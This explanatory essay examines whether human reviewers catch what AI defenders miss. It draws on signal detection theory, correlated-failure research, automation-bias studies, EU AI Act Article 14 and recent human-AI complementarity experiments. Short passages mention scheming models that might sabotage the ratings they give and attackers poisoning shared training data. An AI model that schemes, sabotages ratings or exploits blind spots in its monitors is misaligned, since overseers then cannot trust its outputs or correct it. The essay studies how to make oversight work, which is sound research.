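# Whether human overseers catch what AI defenders miss

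## What it means for a human check to be independent of an AI

Many organisations now have an AI check for problems first. An *AI defender* is a system that watches for threats, faults or misbehaviour and decides what to flag, such as an intruder on a computer network, a suspicious shadow on a mammogram or an act of sabotage by another AI system. In software security, Ghanem (2026) finds in *Builder, Defender, Breaker* that AI already drives intrusion detection, malware classification and alert triage (sorting alarms by urgency). There is usually also a *human overseer*, a person who checks the AI's output or the material it has examined.

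The arrangement is older than language models. In *Systems with Human Monitors*, Sorkin and Woods (1985) described the people on flight decks and in power-plant control rooms as alerted monitors. An automated subsystem judges the state of the process and raises an alarm, and the person decides how to interpret it. This is still the norm for AI agent systems, which are programs that carry out tasks over many steps. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) reports that 74% of the 86 deployed systems Pan and colleagues studied rely primarily on human evaluation.

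Some of the reasons for having a person check an AI are legal. The European Union's AI Act, for instance, requires that people be able to oversee high-risk systems and halt them. Another reason is statistical, since people supposedly miss different things than machines do. Radpour (2026), in *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking*, makes this argument for laboratory safety. If a researcher spots 80% of hazards and an AI assistant spots 70%, then 20% times 30%, or 6%, get past both. That multiplication is valid only if the two sets of misses are unrelated. Radpour treats the error modes of people and models as "entirely distinct", but grants that errors become correlated when people defer to the machine. So whether people catch what AI defenders miss depends on how much the two sets of errors overlap.

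### Counting the misses

Signal detection theory provides terms for what a checker catches and misses. Hanover College's *Signal Detection Theory* introduces them with a wartime radar operator on the south coast of Britain, who has to decide whether the dots on a screen are enemy aircraft or noise. Reporting real aircraft is a hit, and staying silent about them is a *miss*, or false negative. Reporting stray dots is a *false alarm*, or false positive, and staying silent about them is a correct rejection. *Sensitivity*, in the medical sense, is the share of real threats that a checker reports. Parasuraman, Masalonis and Hancock (2000) point out in *Fuzzy signal detection theory* that the same framework fits a person, a machine or the two working jointly, so all three can be measured the same way.

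When an AI and a person both check for threats, each real threat is caught by both, only the AI, only the person, or neither. Suppose the AI misses 100 of 1,000 real threats, and a person checking all the material alone misses 30%. Suppose also that the threats the AI missed are no harder for that person to catch than the others. The table shows how many threats fall into each group.

| | Person reports it | Person misses it | Total |
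|---|---|---|---|
| **AI flags it** | 630 | 270 | 900 |
| **AI misses it** | 70 | 30 | 100 |
| **Total** | 700 | 300 | 1,000 |

The second row shows the AI's 100 misses. The person catches 70 of them, so the *conditional catch rate*, the proportion of the AI's misses that the person catches, is 70%. The other 30 are *shared misses*, real threats that neither checker reports. The two checkers are *independent* when the person is no more likely to miss a threat the AI missed than any other threat. The conditional catch rate then equals the person's ordinary sensitivity, which is 70% here.

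The general rule has one extra term:

P(both miss) = P(AI misses) × P(human misses) + covariance

Covariance measures how strongly the AI's misses and the human's misses are related. It is zero when they are independent, positive when the two checkers tend to miss the same threats, and negative when each does better on the threats the other is more likely to miss. In the table the covariance is zero, so the share of threats that both miss is 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.03, or 30 in 1,000.

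Suppose the same person still misses 300 threats overall, but 70 of them are threats the AI also missed. The person now catches only 30 of the AI's 100 misses. Shared misses rise from 30 to 70, and the covariance is 0.04. The change wouldn't show in the person's own record, because their sensitivity is still 70%. If the person reviews only what the AI has flagged, they catch none of the 100, however skilled they are.

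Researchers have begun to report this overlap directly. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, call the covariance the excess joint error, and Ghanem proposes a ratio of observed to expected shared failures, which would be 1 in the table and about 2.3 in the correlated case. Independence is a property of a pair of checkers, so it can't be determined by testing either one alone. The same reviewer's errors may be independent of one AI's errors and strongly correlated with another's.

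### Accuracy, complementarity and added detection

Discussions of oversight often merge three questions: whether the human is accurate, whether the team is more accurate than its better member (which researchers call *complementarity*), and whether the human catches what the AI missed. The answer to one question does not determine the answers to the others.

In the example, the person detects 70% of threats and the AI detects 90%. If the organisation acts on anything that either of them reports, it finds 970 threats when their misses are independent and 930 in the correlated case, compared with 900 for the AI alone. A reviewer who is worse than the AI can therefore still add detections, and partial correlation reduces that gain but doesn't eliminate it.

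Those detections can come with many more false alarms, however. Suppose the 1,000 threats are scattered among 100,000 items, the AI raises 1,000 false alarms, and the person raises another 5,000 on items the AI had correctly passed over. The AI alone gets 1,100 items wrong. The pair, acting on every report from either side, misses only 30 threats but gets 6,030 items wrong, so accuracy falls even though detection improves. A reviewer who reports every item has a perfect conditional catch rate but is useless, which is why that rate means little without the false-alarm rate beside it. Accuracy can also improve without any gain in detection. If a reviewer looks only at the AI's flags and correctly throws out 800 of its false alarms, the number of errors falls from 1,100 to 300, but all 100 missed threats remain.

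Shi and colleagues collected judgements from 416 people on 3,957 questions related to AI safety, such as whether an AI agent's plan was unsafe or whether a model was lying. Committees of three people working without AI help were right 62.5% of the time, and a Claude Sonnet model was right 65.3% of the time. On the questions that Sonnet got wrong, the committees were right 36.7% of the time. If the errors were independent, that figure would have been 62.5%, so they overlap heavily, with a covariance of about nine percentage points. Even so, the committees were right on enough of Sonnet's errors that a perfect chooser, picking the human answer whenever only the humans were right, would have reached 78.0%. These errors include false alarms as well as misses, so the 36.7% is related to the conditional catch rate for threats but not quite the same.

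Shi and colleagues also ran a version in which an AI split each question into parts and suggested answers to most of them. Human accuracy rose from 62.5% to 64.5% overall, but fell from 36.2% to 21.8% on the questions that the comparison model, Gemini, had got wrong. Overall accuracy alone would therefore suggest that oversight had improved, even though people had become worse at catching what the model missed, which is the purpose of a second check. The groups were not randomly assigned, so the assistance may not explain the whole difference. Still, Xu and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*. On questions where the AI's confidence was low, showing people its two leading answers raised their accuracy where the AI was right but brought no meaningful gain where it was wrong.

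### Why checkers who never meet can fail together

Keeping a person and a machine from seeing each other's work doesn't guarantee that they will err independently. Software engineers in the 1970s and 1980s hoped that separation would make errors independent in N-version programming. In this method, several teams write the same program from one specification without conferring, and a voting mechanism takes the majority answer.

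*A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (Eckhardt and Lee, 1985) showed why separately written programs generally won't fail independently. Let θ(x) be the share of all potential programmers whose version of a program would fail on input x. For a fixed x, two versions picked at random fail independently, so the chance that both fail is θ(x)². Averaged over all inputs, this chance exceeds the square of the average failure rate by the variance of θ, which is zero only if every input is equally hard. Eckhardt and Lee illustrate this with two coins that both come up tails 40% of the time under one condition and 60% under another, with each condition equally likely. Each coin shows tails half the time overall, so independence would predict double tails in 25% of tosses. The actual figure is 26%, although neither coin affects the other.

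The gap gets much wider when difficulty varies more. If 800 of the 1,000 threats are plain and 200 are obscure, the AI might miss 20 of the plain ones and 80 of the obscure ones, 100 in all. The person misses 20% of the plain ones and 70% of the obscure ones, 300 in all. Within each group their misses are independent, so they share 4 misses among the plain threats and 56 among the obscure ones. The person therefore catches 40 of the AI's 100 misses, fewer than the 70 we would expect from the person's overall miss rate of 30%. This happens even though neither defers to the other, because most of the AI's misses are obscure threats, which the person is also bad at catching.

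A person and an AI are less alike than two programmers drawn from the same pool, so they may not find the same cases difficult. Littlewood and Miller's *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software* extended the theory to versions built by different methods and found that this diversity lowers the chance of simultaneous failure. In principle, the covariance can even be negative. The theory doesn't determine how similar the hard cases are for a particular person and a particular model, so that has to be measured.

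The best-known measurement also involves detecting threats. Knight and Leveson's 1986 paper, *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, reported on 27 programs that students at two American universities had written for a simplified anti-missile system. Each program read radar data, determined whether the object was a threat and, if so, signalled the launch of an interceptor. The students were told not to discuss the work with one another. Knight and Leveson ran every program on a million randomly generated cases and compared the results with those of a heavily tested reference version, counting any discrepancy, even in an intermediate result, as a failure.

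Individually, the programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and 23 of the 27 succeeded on more than 99.9% of the cases. But two or more failed together on 1,255 cases, compared with about 126 expected if their failures had been independent, and on two cases eight failed together. Programs from both universities shared the same faults, so common teaching doesn't easily explain them. Four programmers compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which is mathematically equivalent but can give the wrong result at limited numerical precision. Others overlooked one of the ways three points can lie on a straight line. That mistake made one version fail 231 times and another 37 times. The first version failed on all 37 cases where the second did, so it would have caught none of those errors.

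Proponents of N-version programming attacked the experiment, and *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* accused some of them of misdescribing it. Knight and Leveson themselves said that their result came from one small program and might not extend to others. The finding has held up reasonably well, however. Ghanem describes a 2026 replication, not yet peer-reviewed, in which Ron, Baudry and Monperrus had AI coding agents write 48 versions from the original specification and again found substantial joint failure.

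A second checker is still useful. In that replication, a majority vote among three versions cut the average number of failures from roughly 387 to 131. Eckhardt and Lee, using a made-up but plausible spread of difficulty, calculated that five versions would fail about a hundred times less often than one. The independence formula had predicted an improvement of more than a hundred thousand times, so anyone who trusted it would have been dangerously overconfident.

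### Three routes to correlation

The mechanism in Eckhardt and Lee's proof is *common difficulty*, in which both checkers miss a faint or ambiguous item, perhaps for quite different reasons. Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser (2026), in *Complementary Vulnerabilities*, give the example of mammography, where the lesions that radiologists find hard to diagnose are also hard for AI. They want hospitals to count shared errors on their own cases before adopting a model. Relying on the same limited evidence can have a similar effect. Elvers and Elrif (1997), in *The Effects of Correlation and Response Bias in Alerted Monitor Displays*, had people watch a system for abnormal states alongside an automated alarm, and varied how much the person's information overlapped with the alarm's. The greater the overlap, the worse the pair became at telling abnormal states from normal ones.

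*Common origin* means that the errors have the same source. A language model learns largely from text that people wrote, and Amoei and colleagues note that a model trained on medical writing may pick up the rules of thumb that mislead doctors. The item need not be hard for both the person and the model to get it wrong, because they have learned the same mistake. Knight and Leveson's programmers similarly shared a misconception about cosines.

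*Contact* between the checkers can also reduce independence. A person who reads the AI's verdict before forming a view is no longer making a separate judgement, and the influence can run the other way. Amoei and colleagues cite a randomised trial by Everett and colleagues in which a doctor and a model each worked on a diagnosis. In a later analysis of 58 sampled cases, the model reproduced every diagnosis on the doctor's list 48% of the time when it answered second, and 3% of the time when it answered first. The sample is small, and here the model followed the doctor, but such a wide gap suggests that a second opinion can lose much of its independence when the person or model giving it has seen the first.

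## The view that people catch what AI defenders miss

Many researchers want a person to check the AI's work, even though they accept that the two will miss some of the same threats. They expect a person's errors to overlap with the AI's much less than a second AI's errors would. On this view, a reviewer who is worse than the AI at spotting threats can still be useful because they tend to miss different ones.

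### The argument from different origins

People miss threats because they are tired, hurried or distracted, or because they have never come across that kind of threat before. A model misses threats because of gaps in its training data and what its training rewarded. These causes are different enough that there is no obvious reason for people and models to miss the same threats. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* starts from the premise that people and AI make "different kinds of errors", and warns that AI overseers may share blind spots with the systems they monitor.

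Ghanem calls what models have in common the generative substrate, which includes the training text, the weights (the learned numbers that determine a model's behaviour), the training procedure and the surrounding tools. Buying a second checker from another company removes only part of the overlap, because companies train on much of the same public text. Ghanem cites an analysis of about 331,000 programs written by nine models. At least 62% of the programs were vulnerable, and the models made broadly the same coding errors. He also cites Goel and colleagues, who found that models' errors are becoming more correlated as they improve.

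Attackers can also target the material that models share. Carlini and colleagues, whom Ghanem also cites, showed that an attacker could poison web-scale training data at modest cost. Models trained on the same poisoned data could then acquire the same flaw, but a person would not acquire it this way because people are not trained on that data. Inputs crafted to fool one model also often fool related models but seldom fool a person, and people can check information outside the data stream, for instance by phoning a colleague.

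Suppose again that an AI misses 100 of 1,000 threats. A second model also catches 90% of threats, but it is closely related to the first and misses 80 of the same 100, so it adds only 20 detections. A person who catches 40% of threats, but whose misses are unrelated to either model's, would catch 40 of the 100, including 32 of the 80 that both models miss. A weaker reviewer can therefore add twice as many detections as a second strong model.

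Some evidence supports this view. Shi and colleagues found that committees of people corrected more of Claude Sonnet's errors than Gemini did on seven of eight datasets, although the committees were less accurate overall than either model. In every dataset, people correctly answered some questions that both models got wrong. On a scale where 0 means unrelated errors and 1 means identical ones, people and models scored 0.41, while Sonnet and Gemini scored 0.60. People's errors therefore seem to differ more from a model's than another model's errors do, though 0.41 is still far from independence.

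### Who holds it

Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) argue for this view and test part of it in *Human-AI Complementarity*. At Google DeepMind, they studied how people could keep evaluating AI output once AI raters were better at it than most people. They expect people to remain useful partly because AI ability is uneven, so a model that beats people overall may still do worse on particular problems. They also think that a team of people and AI may be harder to game than either alone, and that models will have to keep consulting people about what people want, particularly in new situations.

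Jain and colleagues also see people as a check on rogue systems. A model capable of scheming, that is, pursuing hidden aims while appearing to cooperate, might sabotage the ratings it gives. They write that "we should not fully trust the output from these models (including AI raters)" until people have better means of supervising them. They grant that people scheme too, but say we have much more experience of guarding against that. In an earlier statement, Bridgers, Jain and colleagues called human oversight "critical" to keeping AI models safe.

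Ghanem holds a narrower version of this view. He thinks other tools can supply much of the independence a security process needs, and would reserve people for deciding what the software should do, for accountability, and for "halting a loop whose every internal check may be compromised".

The European Union's AI Act also gives people the job of spotting failures. Article 14, on human oversight, requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to detect "anomalies, dysfunctions and unexpected performance", override the system's output and stop it. The article takes effect on 2 December 2027 for the uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as recruitment, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

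The drafters named automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on a machine's output, and didn't claim that people's errors are independent of the system's. They required providers to enable overseers to remain aware of the bias. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, object that this focus on providers does not adequately address how design and context cause the bias.

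The article comes closest to requiring independent checks in its rule on remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd to a watchlist. At least two competent people must separately verify a match before anyone acts on it, although the law allows exceptions for policing and border control. This protects against false matches, but if the system fails to recognise someone on the watchlist, there is no match for the two people to verify.

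### The fact-checking experiment

Jain and colleagues tested whether people could improve on an AI that was better than them at checking facts. They took 1,918 sentences from answers that Google's Gemini chatbot had given to users in late 2023 and early 2024. Three trained fact-checkers had judged each sentence, and the researchers treated the majority verdict as correct. The AI checker was Gemini 1.5 Pro, further trained for the task. It split each sentence into claims, searched the web, selected quotations, reasoned about each claim and gave a verdict. The researchers ran it 50 times per sentence, discarded badly formatted runs and took the most common verdict as its answer. Its confidence score was the share of the remaining runs that gave that verdict.

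The human raters were 475 people from Prolific, a website that recruits research participants, screened for general competence but not for skill at fact-checking. Working without the AI, they were right 75.1% of the time, compared with 87.7% for the AI. The researchers then kept the AI's verdict wherever its confidence was above 0.62 and used the majority vote of the human raters on the other 280 sentences. On those sentences the AI was right 60.5% of the time and the human vote 71.3%, so combining them raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

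That is a statistically significant gain of about 30 sentences in 1,918, and it came from people who were clearly worse than the AI overall. The figure may be slightly too high, however, because Jain and colleagues chose the 0.62 threshold on the same sentences they used to measure the gain.

The next experiment tested whether the AI could help people with these uncertain cases. It used ten separate groups averaging 72 people. One group worked without the AI's help, eight saw different parts of the AI's work, and one saw the AI argue for both verdicts. The table gives the accuracy of individual raters in three of the groups.

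| What raters saw | All 280 sentences | Where the AI was right | Where the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing from the AI | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and selected quotations | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| The same, plus the AI's reasoning and verdicts | 69.8% | 86% | about 45% |

The last figure is an estimate based on the others in its row and the AI's 60.5% accuracy. Search results with quotations were the only kind of help that significantly raised overall accuracy. They improved raters' accuracy where the AI was right without reducing it where the AI was wrong. When raters also saw the AI's reasoning and verdicts, they followed the AI whether it was right or wrong, which offset much of the accuracy they gained when it was right.

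Raters still over-relied on the AI when the confidence score was added to that full output, and also when they saw only a verdict and a confidence score. A verdict alone caused no significant fall. Bare search results and the two-sided debate made no significant difference either way, perhaps because raters ignored them. The researchers had warned raters in several places that the AI could be misleading, so awareness of the risk, which Article 14 relies on, was not enough to prevent over-reliance here.

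Another 264 people used the quotations, and their majority vote was right on 84.5% of the 280 sentences. That brought the combined accuracy to 91.3%. Some of the improvement may be due to practice, since people from earlier rounds could take part again. In a later round, experienced raters with no AI help brought the combined accuracy to 90.3%, and the quotations no longer gave a significant benefit. By then, the full AI output, including its confidence score, lowered individual accuracy on the 280 sentences from 74.1% to 70.0%.

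### How well the steps hold up

A side experiment gives some support to the claim that people's errors often come from lapses of attention. Jain and colleagues offered some raters a bonus equal to their hourly pay if they got at least 80% of their answers right. Among those working without the AI, accuracy on the sentences the AI had got wrong rose from 61.4% to 67.1%. The result only just reached statistical significance, but it suggests that some of the errors people shared with the AI came from too little effort, which an employer can address. The bonus did not reduce over-reliance among people who saw the AI's reasoning and verdicts.

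Although different causes make different errors plausible, they can still lead to errors on the same items, as Eckhardt and Lee's proof showed. The sentences on which the AI's runs disagreed were harder for people too. The human majority vote was right on 71.3% of them, compared with 80.6% of the full set (an appendix gives 84.7%). But the AI's accuracy fell much further, from 87.7% to 60.5%, which is why people could help there.

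People also share no weights with the models, although the models may have learned some human mistakes from their training text. Reviewers are better protected against poisoned data than against these shared mistakes, but only while they examine the original material. A reviewer who instead reads a compromised model's summary of a computer log can still be misled.

A more general problem is that the argument supports any checker with a different origin, human or not. Ghanem points to rule-based program analysers and to mathematical proofs that code meets its specification. In a 2025 competition run by DARPA, the American defence research agency, automated systems found 54 of 63 planted software flaws without human help. People might have found some of the other nine, but the result shows how much can be detected without them. The case for a human checker is stronger where no such tool exists,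 or where the specification itself may be wrong.

Whether people catch what AI misses also depends on the kind of threat. In one of the datasets that Shi and colleagues used, people and Sonnet judged whether a household robot should carry out a task. Among the tasks that spelled out the objects and actions, people refused 48 unsafe ones that Sonnet accepted, while Sonnet refused only two that people accepted. For deception about insider trading, Sonnet caught four deceptive messages that people missed, and people caught none that Sonnet missed. People did clear 31 honest messages that Sonnet had wrongly flagged, which is useful but doesn't add detections. People may do best on threats they can recognize from everyday experience.

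### What the view predicts

If their different origins made human and AI errors independent, a reviewer would catch the same share of the cases AI missed as of cases in general. A rate well below that would count against this strong form of the view. The weaker claim that people catch some of what AI misses is much more likely to be true, since almost any reviewer will occasionally do so. Jain and colleagues claim only "some level of decorrelation" between human and AI verdicts.

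The results on their 280 sentences come close to the strong prediction. Raters working alone were right 61.5% of the time where the AI was wrong and 67.3% of the time overall. With the bonus, they were right 67.1% and 68.9% of the time. These figures, too, cover false alarms as well as misses.

Broader tests fit the prediction less well. The committees in Shi and colleagues' study did far worse on Sonnet's errors than overall. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, people were right on about half of all items but on only roughly 29% of the items the AI got wrong (8.9% of all items).

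One likely reason for the difference is that the AI had low confidence on all 280 of Jain and colleagues' sentences. Selecting sentences this way removes some of the variation in difficulty that leads humans and the AI to make mistakes on the same items. It also leaves out the AI's confident mistakes. The AI got about 236 of the 1,918 sentences wrong. Its confidence was above 0.62 on about 125 of those, so its verdict stood and the human raters had no chance to correct it.

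## The view that human review adds little

Sceptics of human review doubt that a person overseeing an AI will catch what it misses, though they rarely deny that the same person working alone would catch some of it. They expect overseers to stop checking the AI's work closely, to lack the time and knowledge to check it properly, or to overrule the AI when it is right.

### Watching a machine that is usually right

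The oldest version of this argument is about industrial control rooms. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out that companies automate a process because the machine does it better than the operator, and then ask the operator to make sure the machine is working. People are badly suited to this job because even a motivated person can't watch a display closely for more than about half an hour when hardly anything happens on it. Operators who no longer run the process by hand also lose the skills they need to recognise a fault and take over.

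Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed the later experiments in *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (2010). They found that people check an automated system too rarely, mainly when other tasks compete for their attention. They also found that automation bias leads people to act on a machine's wrong advice and to fail to act when the machine gives no warning. The second error matters most here, because an AI defender that misses a threat gives no warning. Both experts and novices made these errors, and neither training nor instructions reliably prevented them.

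Human review gets harder as the AI improves, because threats become rarer among the items it passes. In the earlier example, where the AI missed 100 of the 1,000 threats among 100,000 items, someone checking the items it passed would find about one threat in every 980. If the AI missed only 10, they would find about one in every 9,800. Reviewers would have little to show for continuing to look, and would almost never be caught if they stopped.

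This argument is strongest for people who monitor a quiet system while doing something else. Parasuraman and Manzey linked complacency to competing tasks, so a reviewer with one task and enough time might do considerably better.

### Rules that ask for more than people can do

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) draws on both of these works to criticise the law. Ben Green, who studies algorithmic fairness at the University of Michigan, surveyed 41 policies that call for people to oversee government algorithms. Some restrict decisions made solely by a machine, some stress that officials are free to overrule the machine, and others require "meaningful" human involvement.

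Green argues that the evidence suggests people can't do what these policies ask of them. He thinks the policies can therefore do harm, because they give agencies a false sense of security about adopting faulty algorithms. An agency can answer criticism by pointing to the official who makes the final decision, and when something goes wrong, the agency and the vendor can avoid responsibility. The official may have had little chance of spotting the error. Overseers are often "on a tight schedule" with many cases to review, as Green put it in comments quoted by Hindi (2025), in *Green: Can having a human reviewer make algorithms fairer?*

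Green would make institutions responsible instead. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one for that decision and provide evidence that any human oversight it proposes works. The public could then review and reject the plan. He would therefore accept human oversight where an agency could show it worked. For an AI defender, the most direct evidence would be the conditional catch rate, for which Article 14 of the AI Act sets no minimum.

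### When the AI is the better judge

Even attentive reviewers can make things worse if they overrule an AI that is usually right. The broadest evidence for this comes from Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone's *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (*Nature Human Behaviour*, 2024). They searched for experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023 that measured how well people and AI did separately and together. Of the 5,126 papers they found, 74 qualified. These covered 106 experiments and yielded 370 effect sizes, because many experiments tested several arrangements.

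Their measure, Hedges' g, is the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation, with a correction for small samples. A negative value in the first five rows of the table means the combination did worse than the better of its two members.

| Comparison | Hedges' g | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Together against the better member, all tasks | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
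| Decision tasks only | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| Creation tasks only | +0.19 | −0.09 to +0.48 |
| Where the AI alone beat the human alone | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |
| Where the human alone beat the AI alone | +0.46 | +0.28 to +0.66 |
| Together against the human alone, all tasks | +0.64 | +0.53 to +0.74 |

Vaccaro and colleagues found that combinations of people and AI usually beat people working alone, but on average did worse than the stronger of the two alone. The losses came in decision tasks, where people choose from a fixed set of options, as they do when deciding whether something is a threat. Showing people the AI's confidence or an explanation made no significant difference. The researchers found no sign that selective publication had produced the overall loss. But results varied enormously between experiments, so the average is a poor guide to any particular arrangement.

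In one of the experiments, people tried to detect fake hotel reviews. The AI alone was right 73% of the time and people alone 55%. People who saw the AI's prediction before deciding were right 69% of the time, much better than people alone but worse than the AI alone. In the same experiment, people classifying birds were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with help from an AI that was right 73% of the time. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at knowing when to trust the AI.

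But we can't tell from the fake-review result how many of the AI's errors people caught. The AI gets 27 of 100 reviews wrong. Each row below shows a hypothetical way for the person and the AI together to get 69 right.

| AI's correct verdicts that the person keeps | AI's errors that the person corrects | Share of AI's errors corrected |
|---|---|---|
| 69 of 73 | 0 of 27 | 0% |
| 59 of 73 | 10 of 27 | 37% |
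| 49 of 73 | 20 of 27 | 74% |

The last row is unlikely for people who were right only 55% of the time on their own, but the 69% figure doesn't rule it out. The bird result is more informative. The AI alone got 73 of every 100 images right, so to reach 90, people must have corrected at least 17 of its 27 errors, or 63%. A team's accuracy sets this kind of minimum only when the team beats its AI.

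Accuracy also treats a missed threat and a false alarm as equally bad. The independent reviewer in the earlier example added 70 detections and 5,000 false alarms, which would be worthwhile if a missed threat did more harm than about 71 false alarms. Vaccaro and colleagues themselves say it may be worth including people in work such as radiology, even when the AI is more accurate on average, if people can reduce rare but very harmful errors.

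In more than 95% of the systems in these experiments, people made the final decision after receiving the AI's input. The losses are therefore evidence about people who decide after seeing an AI's answer, and much weaker evidence about a second checker who examines the same material separately and whose reports are added to the AI's.

### Doctors and newer models

The experiments in the meta-analysis predate most of today's language models. If human intervention does more harm as AI improves, newer trials should show larger losses. *From model failure to system harm* reports that a 2026 meta-analysis of people working with language models found potential benefits, but these depended on the task and there was substantial uncertainty across outcomes. *Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment* summarises an earlier meta-analysis of 52 health care studies, which found that AI generally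 helped clinicians, but that clinicians and AI together outperformed both the clinician alone and the AI alone less often than expected.

Three individual trials studied diagnosis by clinicians with help from a language model. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a trial in which Goh and colleagues gave half of 50 physicians access to a language model. In *From Tool to Teammate*, Everett and colleagues had 70 clinicians work with a customised GPT system that compared its assessment with theirs. The *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology* tested clinicians on complex kidney cases and counted an answer as right if the correct diagnosis was among the top three. The trials scored answers differently, so the rows of the table aren't comparable with one another.

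| Trial | Clinicians without AI | Clinicians with AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 physicians, 2024 | 74% | 76% | 16 points above the unaided group |
| 70 clinicians | 75% | 85% or 82%, depending on who went first | 90% |
| Kidney cases | 37.2% | 57.5% | 77.1% |

The AI alone scored highest in all three trials, although its lead over the teams in the second trial was not statistically significant. These results would give a hospital some reason to leave the doctor out if it cared only about average diagnostic accuracy on written cases.

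In the kidney trial, much of the gap probably came from correct AI suggestions that clinicians didn't adopt. Simple deference doesn't seem to be the cause, since clinicians rarely changed a right answer to a wrong one after seeing the AI's suggestion. Pranav Rajpurkar reported something similar at the *Third annual transplant AI symposium*. In a study of 227 radiologists reading chest X-rays, AI assistance didn't improve performance on average because the radiologists gave the AI's output too little weight.

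The arguments against human review are hard to combine. Doctors who give too little weight to an AI that is more accurate than they are will lower the team's accuracy, but they also keep more of the judgement they need to catch the AI's misses. If they always deferred, they would match the AI's accuracy but catch nothing it missed. A low team score could therefore come from reviewers who are still useful as a second check.

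### Why combining two good judges can fail

People's biases can't be the whole explanation, because combining two judgements can reduce accuracy even when both judges are unbiased and know how uncertain they are. Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024) prove this in *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* for two or more judges who each estimate the probability that an item is, say, a threat. They assume that each judge is *calibrated*, so that, for example, 75% of the items a judge rates as 75% likely to be threats really are threats. Working alone, a judge flags anything above 50%. A combining rule turns the judges' probabilities into a single verdict, and the same probabilities always produce the same verdict. Peng and colleagues assume nothing about how the judges' estimates are related.

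They call a rule reliable if its accuracy is never below that of the least accurate judge, in any possible situation. This sounds like an easy standard to meet. But for two judges with probabilities p₁ and p₂, they prove that every reliable rule C has the form

C(p₁, p₂) = round(pₖ)

for one fixed judge k, whenever both probabilities lie strictly between 0 and 1. (Ties at exactly ½ can go either way, as long as they always go the same way.) In other words, the rule must always follow the same judge unless another judge is completely certain. Averaging the probabilities, taking a majority vote and following the more confident judge will all sometimes do worse than every judge working alone.

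The proof works by finding probabilities at which a rule overrules a judge, then constructing a situation in which overruling the judge is a mistake. Applying that method to averaging gives the following example with 18 items.

| Number of items | Truth | Person's estimate | AI's estimate | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | Threat | 75% | 100% | 88% |
| 6 | Threat | 100% | 75% | 88% |
| 1 | Threat | 100% | 33% | 67% |
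| 1 | Threat | 33% | 100% | 67% |
| 2 | Harmless | 75% | 33% | 54% |
| 2 | Harmless | 33% | 75% | 54% |

The person and the AI are both calibrated. Each gives 75% to eight items, six of which are threats, and 33% to three items, one of which is a threat. Alone, each misses one threat and raises two false alarms, for three errors. They never give 33% to the same item, so the average of their estimates is always above 50%. Averaging therefore flags every item and makes four errors.

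All four of those errors are false alarms, though, and averaging catches the threat that the AI missed. Here the combination is less accurate than either judge but better at detection. Averaging can also make detection worse. Suppose we swap the threats and the harmless items and subtract every probability from 100%. There are now four threats. The person and the AI each miss two, and the person working alone would catch both of the AI's misses. But the average for each threat is 46%, so averaging misses all four. The way an organisation combines the two judgements can therefore prevent even an excellent second check from adding anything.

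The exception for certainty suggests an arrangement that does work, in which the organisation follows the AI unless the person is certain it is wrong. In the table, that would leave only two errors, both false alarms. A 95% estimate isn't certain enough, because a person who is right 95% of the time overall may be right much less often when the AI disagrees.

The theorem therefore gives limited support to scepticism about human review. It rules out a guarantee of success but doesn't show that combinations usually fail. Peng and colleagues note that combinations can succeed when the judges err independently, or when someone has data on how the judges' estimates relate to each other and to the truth. An organisation could collect such data by having people and the AI judge the same cases separately.

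### How low the catch rate should be

If deference is the main problem, reviewers who can see the AI's verdict should catch a much smaller share of its misses than they would if it were hidden. Someone who detects 70% of threats alone might catch only 10 or 20 of every 100 threats the AI misses, and that share should fall further as the AI becomes more reliable. If reviewers lack the time or skill, they should catch few of the misses even with the verdict hidden. The argument that the AI is more accurate than people allows for a higher catch rate, but only if reviewers also raise many false alarms or overrule the AI on many cases it got right.

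The experiments described earlier partly support the prediction about deference. In the studies by Jain and colleagues and by Shi and colleagues, people with AI help did much worse than people without it on the items the AI got wrong. They still got a fair number of those items right, so the claim that human review adds nothing is too strong. In both studies, however, people had to answer a question about every item. An operator who watches a quiet screen and has to decide when to look more closely could do considerably worse.

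## The view that independence depends on how the review is arranged

Supporters of human review expect people to miss different threats than the AI does, and sceptics expect people to follow the AI or get in its way. A third group thinks neither claim holds for people in general, because independence depends on the particular person, the AI and the cases they work on. They think an organisation can measure this independence, and can lose it by showing the person the AI's answer too early. Ghanem makes this argument about software security, and Amoei and colleagues make it about doctors who use language models.

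The idea goes back at least to *Human-machine diversity in the use of computerised advisory systems* (Strigini, Povyakalo and Alberdi, 2003), which compares two ways of using a tool that marks suspicious areas on mammograms. A reader can examine the mammograms without the tool's marks and then reconsider after seeing them, or look at both together, which is faster but may bias the reader. Strigini and colleagues doubted that instructions alone would keep readers to the first procedure, because readers might slip into the second without noticing.

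AI models can also fail to follow instructions to judge independently. In the trial described in *From Tool to Teammate*, the researchers told the model to analyse each case itself before considering the doctor's answer. It still repeated the doctor's diagnoses far more often when it answered second. Withholding the other checker's answer is safer than asking a person or model to ignore it.

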